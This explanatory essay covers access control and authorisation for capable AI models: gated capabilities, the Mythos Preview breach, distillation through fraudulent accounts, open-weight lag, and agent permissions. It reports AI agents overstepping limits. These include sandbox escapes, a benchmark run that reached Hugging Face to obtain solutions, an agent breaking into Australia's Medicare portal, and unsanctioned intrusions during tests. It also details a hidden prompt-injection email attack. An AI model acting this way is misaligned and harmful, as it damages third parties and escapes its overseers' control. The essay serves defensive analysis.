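The component that decides whether a user has permission should work from records that the user cannot edit. For example, arguing with Claude does not change the permissions listed for a tester's account in Anthropic's database.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's version of this idea. Everyone gets the capable model, but when the system detects an attempt to use a dual-use capability, a permission-checking layer looks up whether the user has passed a review. The tester would get the exploit, an unapproved user would not, and someone asking for a recipe would never encounter the check. Shah and colleagues argue that this lets a developer offer the capable model to more people, and that the check supplements refusal training with a layer "which simple jailbreaking cannot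 bypass".

That is plausible for the lookup but less so for the detector that triggers it. If an attacker disguises the exploit as routine debugging and the detector misses it, no lookup takes place. Shah and colleagues also describe an option that needs no detector, in which the public gets a model without the capability and approved users reach the full model through a separate, secured connection. How well this works depends on how thoroughly the capability was removed from the public model.

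*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* suggested a way to make the detector harder to evade. The developer would concentrate the model's virology knowledge in one part of the network, called an expert module, and an outside mechanism would detect when that module activated. An attacker who kept the module inactive to avoid the permission check would also lose the knowledge stored there. The idea was untested in 2025. Researchers have since built such modules, but mainly to switch them off or remove them rather than to monitor when they activate.

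### Removable modules

During training, a calculation called the gradient shows how to adjust each weight to reduce the model's errors. Gradient routing restricts which weights are adjusted when the model trains on a given piece of text. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) used it to train four small modules in each layer of a model, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. In their main experiment, training on virology text always adjusted the virology module but adjusted the shared core of the network only half the time.

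A service could then run each request with only the modules in the user's grant. The bank's tester would get the cybersecurity module but not the virology one. A prompt cannot switch on a module that the server has left out, but it can still draw on anything the core has learned.

The obvious alternative is to train a separate model for each set of permissions, leaving the forbidden material out of the training data. Roland and colleagues trained five such models, and their single modular model, with 800 million parameters, nearly matched all five using a fifth of the training compute. Four modules allow 16 combinations, and running several modules at once did not weaken the retained skills.

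The modular design did best when the researchers left half of the training data unlabelled. They measured the remaining ability as the percentage of its training an ordinary model needs to predict the forbidden text equally well. The modular model scored 60%, while data filtering scored 85% because it had let the unlabelled virology through. In small models, much of this ability is probably general knowledge of language rather than knowledge of the removed subject. The gap between removed and retained subjects widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

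A simpler method, adding adapters to a model trained without the forbidden subjects, did about as well when all the data had labels. Roland and colleagues did not test their design on a frontier-scale model, or after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They measured how well the models predicted text, which is only a proxy for whether the models could help somebody carry out an attack.

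*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts a trained mixture-of-experts model instead of training one from scratch. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. The method copies the experts used most for hazardous text relative to general text, then trains the model so that training on hazardous text changes only the copies. The router learns to send hazardous text to the copies and ordinary text elsewhere. Developers can then make a public version by removing the copies and applying a light round of unlearning, while authorised users keep the full model.

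In Qwen3.5-35B, an open-weight model, removing the new experts lowered the score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology by 48.4 points, while a test of general knowledge moved by less than 3. The researchers then continued training on 250 million tokens of standard data, to see whether the hazardous knowledge would return:

| Version of the model | Hazardous biology score before further training | After further training |
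|---|---|---|
| Removable experts | 32.4% | 42.8% |
| Strongest rival unlearning method | 44.1% | 78.3% |

The original model scored 83.2%, and guessing would give about 25%, so the rival method lost most of its effect while the removable experts kept most of theirs. This is the strongest result so far for this kind of access control. But retraining on standard data is a weak test, and someone who deliberately retrained the public version on virology papers would presumably recover more of the original performance.

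El Feghali and colleagues publish the model as a single file and use a secret key to rearrange about 5% of its weights. The rearranged model has abilities that the published version lacks. In their test, a model with 180 million parameters recalled all 400 invented biographies with the key and none without it, and having only 90% of the key barely helped. The method can add as little as 5% to the computation needed for training. However, an approved user could pass the key to someone else, and the developer could not revoke it because both people would already have the file.

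Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, give reasons for caution about all such designs. They fitted a small model with 84 internal controls, which a gateway could set differently for each user, and searched for settings that suppressed hazardous knowledge. On test questions left out of the search, the suppression fell by half or more, and for cybersecurity the effect reversed. Combining two restrictions usually still suppressed the hazardous knowledge, but settings that did little harm separately could together damage the model's fluency and ordinary science knowledge. A developer that sold permissions in this form would have to test the combinations its customers use as well as each permission separately.

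## Where access control fails or does not reach

A developer that gives approved users a stronger model has to prevent everyone else from using it. Anthropic failed to do this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day it announced the model.

### The Mythos Preview breach

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but withheld it from the public, offering it only through Project Glasswing for defensive work. In testing, the model had found thousands of unknown software flaws and written working exploits. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and reports around 40 further organisations.

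On the same day, a handful of people began using the model. They belonged to a private Discord channel whose members collected information about unreleased AI models. Bloomberg first reported the access two weeks later, on 21 April, citing documents and a person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that Bloomberg also saw screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that the group could use the model. The account of how the group gained access and what it did with the model depends much more on Bloomberg's source.

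Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment. It said it had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond that environment or affected its own systems. According to VKTR, a trade publication, Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut off their access, or whether they had used the model's offensive abilities.

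Bloomberg's source said that the group had not used the model for cybersecurity. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* reports that the group built simple websites, and that one member claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models. If the account of the websites is true, the requests contained nothing for a content classifier to flag, because they were harmless and the only problem was that the people sending them were not authorized to use the model.

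Kyars (2026), a blogger, pieced the public reports together into a sequence. If that sequence is right, a different control was missing at each step:

| What reportedly happened | What was missing |
|---|---|
| A contractor who evaluated Anthropic's models had a valid login to the evaluation systems | A separate grant for each model, so that the login did not reach Mythos Preview |
| The group guessed the model's web address from naming conventions that had leaked in a breach at Mercor, an AI training startup | Unpredictable addresses, though these would only have slowed the group down |
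| The vendor's environment accepted the contractor's login at that address | A check, on every request, that this user may use this model |
| Other members of the group used the model too | A login tied to one person and one device |
| They used it regularly for two weeks | Monitoring of who was using the model and from where |
| They still had access when Bloomberg published its story | Fast revocation |

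The check on every request matters most, because it would have made a correct guess at the address produce an error message. Saltzer and Schroeder advised against relying on attackers not knowing a system's design, and Anthropic's naming habits stopped being secret once another company lost the data. There is less evidence about monitoring. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests it may have learned of the intrusion from Bloomberg.

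The Next Web says the weakness lies in the gap between the controls on Anthropic's own systems and those on the vendor's. Anthropic's current verification programme has a similar gap, because for most of its rules on devices and logins it relies on the organisation's own statement that it complies.

In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, estimates that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and says a leak "was bound to happen". To illustrate with invented numbers, if 2,000 people have access and each has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the model in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 86%. With 25 people, the most that Anthropic now allows an organisation in its top tier, the chance is about 2.5%. Lindner also concluded that China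 must already have the model if a Discord group could get it. That is a guess, but a developer would be unwise to assume it is wrong.

For two weeks, a Discord channel had a tool that Anthropic had built a programme to give to defenders. Tech Brew, citing Axios, reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), one of the main defenders of the country's critical systems, did not have access during that time.

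### Resold access and fraudulent accounts

The Discord group had a member with a genuine login, but outsiders without such a contact can buy access from a reseller. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes proxy services that resell Claude to Chinese AI labs. These services spread their customers' requests across many fraudulent accounts, on Anthropic's API and on other companies' cloud platforms, and replace any account that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

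When a reseller invents a customer, Anthropic's records describe that customer instead of the person who wrote the request. Similarly, the records of a stolen account still describe its legitimate owner.

The largest case Anthropic has made public concerns distillation, the use of one model's outputs to train another. On 23 February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. All three mostly wanted Claude's strongest skills, such as programming, using software tools and reasoning through long tasks.

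Safeguards that screen content could do little about this, because the requests looked ordinary. Anthropic's example is a prompt for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, and thousands of honest customers might send something similar. The campaign became visible only when variations of one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Limits on each account would not have helped much either, since 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 each, which a busy programmer could also reach.

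Anthropic therefore had to work out which accounts belonged together. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic, and Anthropic used request metadata to trace them to particular researchers at the lab. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

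The fraudsters most often gained access through programmes for education, security research and startups, and Anthropic has since tightened verification for all three. A programme that has lower requirements for students or security researchers gives other people a reason to pose as them.

This account comes from Anthropic, which competes with the three companies and has not published the underlying records. None of the three had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. According to a Chinese commentary, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), Moonshot later denied that its Kimi K3 model owed its gains to distillation and credited its own architecture. That denial is about how Moonshot built one later model, so it does not settle whether Moonshot's staff used the accounts.

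### Mistaken approvals and approved users who abuse access

Sometimes a developer approves an account it should have rejected. OpenAI tells users of Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of its security programme, that it "corrected a technical issue in our verification process" and removed access from the individual accounts affected. It calls this its own error and apologises. Those users can reapply under the current rules, but approval is not guaranteed.

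OpenAI's notice does not specify the fault, the number of accounts or how long they had access. Presumably the process approved people without properly completing one of its checks. Some of those people may have been genuine defenders who lost access through no fault of their own.

The error probably did little harm, because Blue barely helps anyone write exploits. The same mistake in Daybreak Red would have been far more serious. Because OpenAI recorded approvals account by account, it could identify the affected grants and withdraw them.

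Someone who was properly approved can also misuse their access later. The contractor in the Mythos case is the clearest public example. The contractor had a genuine login and a real job evaluating Anthropic's models, so a check of identity and employment would have found nothing wrong. The contractor then reportedly helped outsiders use a model that Anthropic had not cleared them to use. The group said it was motivated by curiosity. Someone who wanted money could have sold the same access to criminals, and Anthropic might then have learned of it from an attack rather than a news report.

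### Mistakes by approved partners

Access control also does not protect against an honest user's mistakes. One of Anthropic's partners built tests of hacking ability in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had left Claude connected to the open internet. In four cases, Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

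Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. When it reviewed that set in August, it found the fourth incident, from January 2026. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

Everyone involved had permission to use the models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two faults in the models' behaviour, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Stopping a model from acting on such faults requires limits on what the model may do, separate from rules about who may use it.

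The partner was running the models without their usual cyber safeguards, as is normal in such tests. Users in trusted access programmes also have fewer safeguards to catch their mistakes than members of the public do.

### Open-weight models

Rules about accounts cannot restrict a model that anyone can download. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that a developer that publishes a model's weights also loses monitoring, classifiers and bans, and that users can often undo refusal training. Fable 5 was withdrawn from everyone during its brief suspension in June 2026, but a developer cannot do this with a model whose weights it has published.

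AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, and the testers tried again. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.2's successor between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM's developer, Z.ai, but their result is consistent with AISI's finding on the earlier model.

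The practical question is how soon an open-weight model can do what a restricted one does today. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears.

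The lag in hacking ability is longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) measures it with an index built from cybersecurity tests.

| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, US models only | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
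| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |

These figures come from different tests, models and dates, so the gap between the general and cyber estimates is only approximate. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. This matters because approved users may have a restricted model for months before the public gets anything as strong.

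Lee and Barry published their estimate before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were released. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two models did about equally well at attacking three new simulated networks. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June, about five months before anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July.

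To limit the danger before publishing the weights, Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). This makes sense for an open-weight developer, since people can't misuse a skill the model lacks, even without access controls. Yet the model still kept up with Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated attacks. Breaking into a network also involves steps such as finding passwords and moving between machines, so reducing one skill may leave much of the danger in place. Somebody with the weights could also try to restore the skill through further training.

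### Whether a delay is worth having

Some people conclude from the short lag that restrictions are pointless. A criminal who cannot get Mythos can wait about half a year and download something similar, with no passport check and no monitoring. The downloaded model may also be cheaper to use, since a long attempt at one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. In the meantime, the restrictions inconvenience or exclude many honest users.

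The usual reply is that restricting access gives defenders time. Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers could have searched for the same flaws at the same time as defenders.

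But a flaw stays dangerous until the fix reaches people's computers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) studied the "patch gap", the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before it ships the update that contains them. GLM-5.3 used those changes to find the flaws and write attacks on them. A user could lose files, saved passwords and login cookies just by loading a malicious page. The full report, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), covers six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

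Every fix that a defender publishes can also help an attacker with an open-weight model find the flaw. Anthropic's figure of 10,000 counts flaws found, but the number fixed on users' machines before August would better measure what the delay achieved. The experiment suggests that software makers need to ship updates sooner after publishing the changes. It is a weak reason to abandon the head start, because GLM-5.3 had the fixes to work from, and working from a fix is much easier than finding an unknown flaw.

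Even when updates are ready, somebody has to install them. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical disclosures in October 2026, nicknamed "Black October", that strained the people who respond to security emergencies. Lambert takes the strain as a sign that the system is working, since more people are now trying to patch the internet. The strain also suggests that known flaws have begun to accumulate faster than the available staff can fix them, and a longer head start for finding flaws would not relieve that staff shortage.

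Open-weight models help defenders too, including those the access programmes turn away. A freelance penetration tester who cannot get Daybreak Red can download GLM-5.3 instead. Clem Delangue, the head of the open-model host Hugging Face, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more, and his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster. A ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, which is faster than a hospital can change its defences. Both can be right, since a skilled freelancer benefits immediately while a hospital with old software and no security team may gain nothing.

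The length of the delay also depends partly on access control. If rival labs can copy Claude through thousands of false accounts, open models will catch up sooner, so catching those accounts may give defenders more time, though it is hard to say how much. 佘 notes that Chinese labs went quiet for about two months after Anthropic strengthened its defences, which critics took as proof that the labs had depended on copying. Then Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which 佘 considers the best counterexample. A successful model built under tighter defences shows that copying Claude isn't the only way to make progress, but it does not rule out that earlier copying helped.

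The claim that restrictions are pointless seems too strong for cybersecurity, where defenders can use the restricted model to find and repair the weaknesses that attackers would look for. A six-month lag also gives approved defenders a continuing advantage. As long as closed models keep improving and open ones keep trailing, these defenders will have better tools than anything their attackers can download. The advantage is largest just after a sudden jump in ability, such as the one AISI saw in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

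A restriction on a task loses its purpose once an open model can do that task equally well. A developer that wants its restrictions to stay useful has to check them regularly against the models people can download, and lift those that no longer serve a purpose.

The case for delay may be weaker in biology, where defenders would find a lag of any length harder to use. Mozilla can fix a browser and send the update to its users within weeks, but a vaccine against a new pathogen has to be tested, manufactured and distributed, and six months' warning may not be enough for that. AISI also warns that its cyber results support no conclusions about other abilities, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter.

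## Permission to use a model and the model's permission to act

Account access rules determine who can use a model. An AI agent, meaning a model that uses tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account, also needs permission to act. "Authorisation" can therefore refer to either kind of permission. For example, Anthropic may authorise a penetration tester to use Claude Mythos 5.2, and the tester's employer may authorise the agent that runs on Mythos to read one folder or scan one server.

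In Lampson's access matrix, the tester and the agent would have separate rows. The tester's row lists capabilities, such as exploit-writing, while the agent's row lists files, tools and network addresses. Either row can be right while the other is wrong:

| | The agent can reach only what its task needs | The agent can reach too much |
|---|---|---|
| An approved person is using the model | The tester asks for an exploit, and the agent can run it only against the bank's test server | The tester's request is legitimate, but the agent can also reach the bank's live customer records |
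| Somebody else is using the model | A thief with the tester's login gets the exploit, but the agent cannot reach the live records | The thief can send the agent into the live records |

Stricter identity checks help only with cases in the bottom row, and tighter limits on the agent help only with those in the right-hand column. The four break-ins that Anthropic traced to a partner's misconfigured tests belong at the top right, because the partner was entitled to use Claude but had left the agents connected to the open internet.

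### The confused deputy

In computer security, a program that lets someone misuse its permissions is called a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, on a machine that many customers shared. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

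The compiler was a deputy because it acted for somebody else. It was confused because it held permissions from both the operators and the customer and did not track whose it was using. Hardy's remedy was to make the customer supply a permission with the file name. The compiler would then have tried to open the billing file with the customer's permission, and failed.

Prompt injection causes the same problem in AI agents. An attacker puts text where a model will read it, such as in an email or on a web page, and the model treats the text as an instruction. Because the agent holds the permissions of the person it works for, the attacker can use them through the agent. A customer could trick Hardy's compiler only through the field that took a file name, whereas an attacker can try to trick an agent through anything it reads. The user's request and the attacker's text reach the model in one sequence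 of tokens. Developers mark which parts come from the user and train the model to prioritize them, but the training sometimes fails.

User verification does not stop this attacker, who does not need an account with the developer. A content classifier may not help much either, because "forward this email" is an ordinary request.

### An email assistant with too many permissions

Suppose the tester uses an email assistant that can read and send mail. The mailbox contains a report on an unpatched flaw in the bank's payment server. An attacker sends the tester a conference invitation. The email includes an instruction below the signature, in white text on a white background, for any AI assistant to find the latest report on the payment server, forward it to an outside address and leave the invitation out of its summary. The tester then asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail.

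If the assistant signs in as the tester, it inherits all of the tester's permissions. A model that follows the hidden instruction will search the mailbox and forward the report. Every check will pass because the login is valid and the tester is allowed to read the report and write to strangers, and the log will list the tester as the sender.

Summarizing this morning's messages requires only permission to read them, so under least privilege the employer would give the assistant a credential that allows only that and expires after an hour. The model might still follow the hidden instruction, but its search would not find the report, which is older, and the mail server would block any message it tried to send. The attacker could still spoil the summary, for example by making the assistant leave out a real warning from the bank. The employer also has to block other ways for data to leave the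 mailbox. If the assistant can open web links, the attacker can have it visit an address that contains text copied from the mailbox, and the attacker's web server will record the text.

Later the tester wants the assistant to answer the bank, which does involve reading older messages and sending a reply. The employer can let the assistant write drafts and have a separate program send each one only after the tester approves it. That program must show the tester the actual recipient, text and attachments. If the model described the email instead, the attacker's text could make it describe the stolen report as a registration form.

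Approval works only if people pay attention, and somebody who approves sixty routine replies a day will eventually click without reading. The employer could ask for fewer approvals by exempting some recipients. Exempting everyone who has already written to the tester would also exempt the attacker. Exempting colleagues at the same firm would be safer, as long as nobody has taken over a colleague's account.

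OpenAI used restrictions of this kind when it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a command line with limited network access and lists user confirmations among the safeguards.

### Delegated credentials

The hour-long credential in this example is a delegated credential, which lets a program act for a person within set limits. OAuth is the usual standard for issuing one. When the tester connects the assistant to the mailbox, the browser opens the mail provider's own page. The tester signs in there and sees which permissions the assistant is requesting. If the tester agrees, the provider gives the assistant an access token, so the assistant never receives the password.

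The provider can tell from the token which program it belongs to, which user that program acts for, what the program may do (the scope) and when the permission ends. The assistant attaches the token to each request, and the mail server refuses any request that is outside the scope or arrives after the token expires. The tester can withdraw the permission without changing the password.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is considering how to apply identity and authorisation standards to AI agents. Its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside tools and data, uses OAuth as its primary method for authorising agents.

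OAuth does not solve the confused deputy problem on its own. A token that covers reading and sending is equally valid whether the assistant is following the tester's request or the attacker's text, because the mail server can check only which program sent the request. A token's scope is also only as narrow as the service allows. If the mail provider offers nothing narrower than "read all mail", the employer has to put its own program between the assistant and the mailbox to filter the messages. Short expiry times matter because somebody who steals an ordinary token can use it until it expires.

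### An identity for the agent

If the assistant signs in as the tester, an investigator cannot tell from the log which of them sent a message, and the employer cannot suspend the assistant without also locking out the tester. Giving the assistant its own identity solves both problems, and the log can then record that it sent the message on the tester's behalf.

Booth and colleagues list several existing standards that could help. One, SPIFFE, issues cryptographic identities to running programs, so an agent can prove which program it is. Another, SCIM, automates creating and removing identities across many systems. An employer that retires an agent could use it to remove the agent's accounts everywhere, including any that staff had forgotten.

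Separate identities also matter when several people share an agent. Suppose the tester's consultancy runs one assistant with access to all twelve employees' mailboxes. A junior employee asks how much the director earns, and the assistant finds the answer in the director's mail. This is a confused deputy problem, even though it involves no prompt injection. To prevent it, the mail system should allow an action only if both the assistant and the person who asked have permission for it.

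That rule works for single documents but not always for combinations of them. One question in the concept paper is how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the user may see the result. A junior employee might be allowed to see the firm's travel bookings and its client list, but together these could reveal which client is about to have an unannounced test, which the director wants to keep secret.

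Booth and colleagues also ask how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. The permissions for summarising the morning's mail are easy to list, but those for "sort out the problem with the bank" are much harder. An employer could start the agent with few permissions and let it request temporary ones as the work proceeds. This brings back the problem of people approving requests without reading them, so this approach probably suits rare and serious permissions better than routine ones.

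NIST has not settled these questions. Its paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and NIST plans a project to demonstrate possible answers. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI" for "Super Intelligence", the US administration's name for AI. By November 2026 NIST had published a summary of the comments and was still collecting feedback, but it had not issued its planned practical guide. The project will begin with agents inside businesses, where an organisation has more control over the agents and the systems they use, and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

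### Separating instructions from data

Narrow permissions limit the damage an injected instruction can do, while other designs try to prevent it from determining the agent's actions at all. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes one such design, CaMeL, which uses two models. A planning model reads only the user's request and turns it into a short program. A reading model extracts information from emails and other untrusted text but cannot use tools.

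Suppose the tester asks the assistant to send the latest invoice to the address in the bank's last email. The planning model writes a program with four steps: find the email, extract the address, find the invoice and send it. The reading model extracts the address. If the email contains an injected instruction, the reading model might return the attacker's address, but it cannot add a step to the program or replace the invoice with the report on the payment server.

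The program also needs protection against a false address. CaMeL records where each piece of data came from and checks that record against a security policy before it uses a tool. The policy might allow the assistant to send invoices to addresses in the firm's own contact list but require approval for an address taken from an email. Ordinary software performs this check, so the wording of the email cannot override it.

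This protection makes the agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as managing email and booking travel, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The method also works poorly for tasks in which untrusted text is supposed to determine the actions. If the tester says "do whatever the bank asks in its latest email", the planning model cannot write the program without the text of that email.

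Booth and colleagues want to explore a similar record for businesses, which would track the origin of prompts and data so that a system could take it into account before an agent acts. They ask which controls can prevent prompt injection and which can limit the harm after an injection succeeds.

### Agents in weak sandboxes

A developer might hope to train an agent well enough that broad permissions do no harm. Anthropic has tested this by giving models tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. According to Help Net Security's report on the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, that model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

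This is a large improvement, but a business that gives an agent too much access cannot rely on the improvement for protection. If an agent had an independent 3.1% chance of giving in to each temptation, it would have about an even chance of giving in at least once across 22 of them. Ordinary work should present fewer temptations than a test designed to provide them. But Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

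Behaviour can also change greatly between versions. In these tests, Mythos 5 misused what it could reach more than twelve times as often as Mythos 5.2, so a business that gave identical permissions to an agent on each model could face very different risks. A later model could be worse again, and the business might not discover this until something went wrong. Changing the model does not, however, expose files that the agent has no way to open.

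*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic evaluation that separates whether a model goes outside its sandbox from what it does there. Siren gives the model a routine task and places something helpful outside the sandbox. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but then misbehaved far less often than earlier models. The 3.1% figure probably counts some of that later misbehaviour, not every step outside.

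Anthropic found that simple changes to a deployment reduced how often models reached outside their sandbox by up to 96%. It tried describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, and giving the model a tool to report weaknesses. If a model reached outside in a third of cases, a 96% reduction would still leave it doing so in about one case in 75. These changes take little effort and seem well worth making, but they still depend on the model's cooperation. Anthropic also used Siren to tune "auto mode", a feature in many of its products that checks an agent's actions before they run.

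In a test, the UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the usual cyber safeguards switched off and internet access deliberately left on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer enables internet access as standard in its cyber tests.

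Sandboxes can fail too. During external testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. A more serious case at OpenAI became public in July 2026. Models taking a hacking benchmark used a previously unknown flaw in software on OpenAI's own network to reach the internet, then got into Hugging Face's systems to try to obtain the benchmark's solution. Good behaviour is therefore still worth training for, since it may be all that stops an agent from exploiting a flaw it finds in its sandbox.

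### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the safeguards typical of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) takes much of its timeline from documents that the government later released to parliament.

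The agent first tried to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and failed. It then turned to the Medicare portal and found a way, without an account or password, to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public reporting interface. OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. It found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or deleted anything.

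Verifying the user would not have prevented this, because OpenAI was using its own model for a legitimate task. A list of approved websites might not have helped either, since a list for research on medical spending could easily include an official statistics portal. OpenAI could have let the agent download published reports but not send its own input to the server. That would have been safer, though the agent would have missed any statistics the portal provides only in response to a query. A monitor could also have paused the agent after its failed attempt to get non-public data, before it reached the Medicare portal.

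OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of agent runs. OpenAI notified Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after OpenAI's email. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) also reports that three other government systems were potentially compromised.

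Services Australia could not have revoked the agent's permission, because it had never given any. Its own defence was to fix the flaw, and it could have done so sooner if OpenAI had reported the breach promptly. To the agency, the agent came from an untrusted outside source, the case NIST has left for later.

### The Binance theft

In October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group, as Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. North Korea has denied involvement.

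Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises Binance's account of the attack. In June an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets, which hold its customers' cryptocurrency, downloaded a compromised programming tool. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews for a job at a company that did not exist, the second engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware.

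On 20 October the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers. They emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes, then moved on to others. By 3 November, exchanges and investigators had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets.

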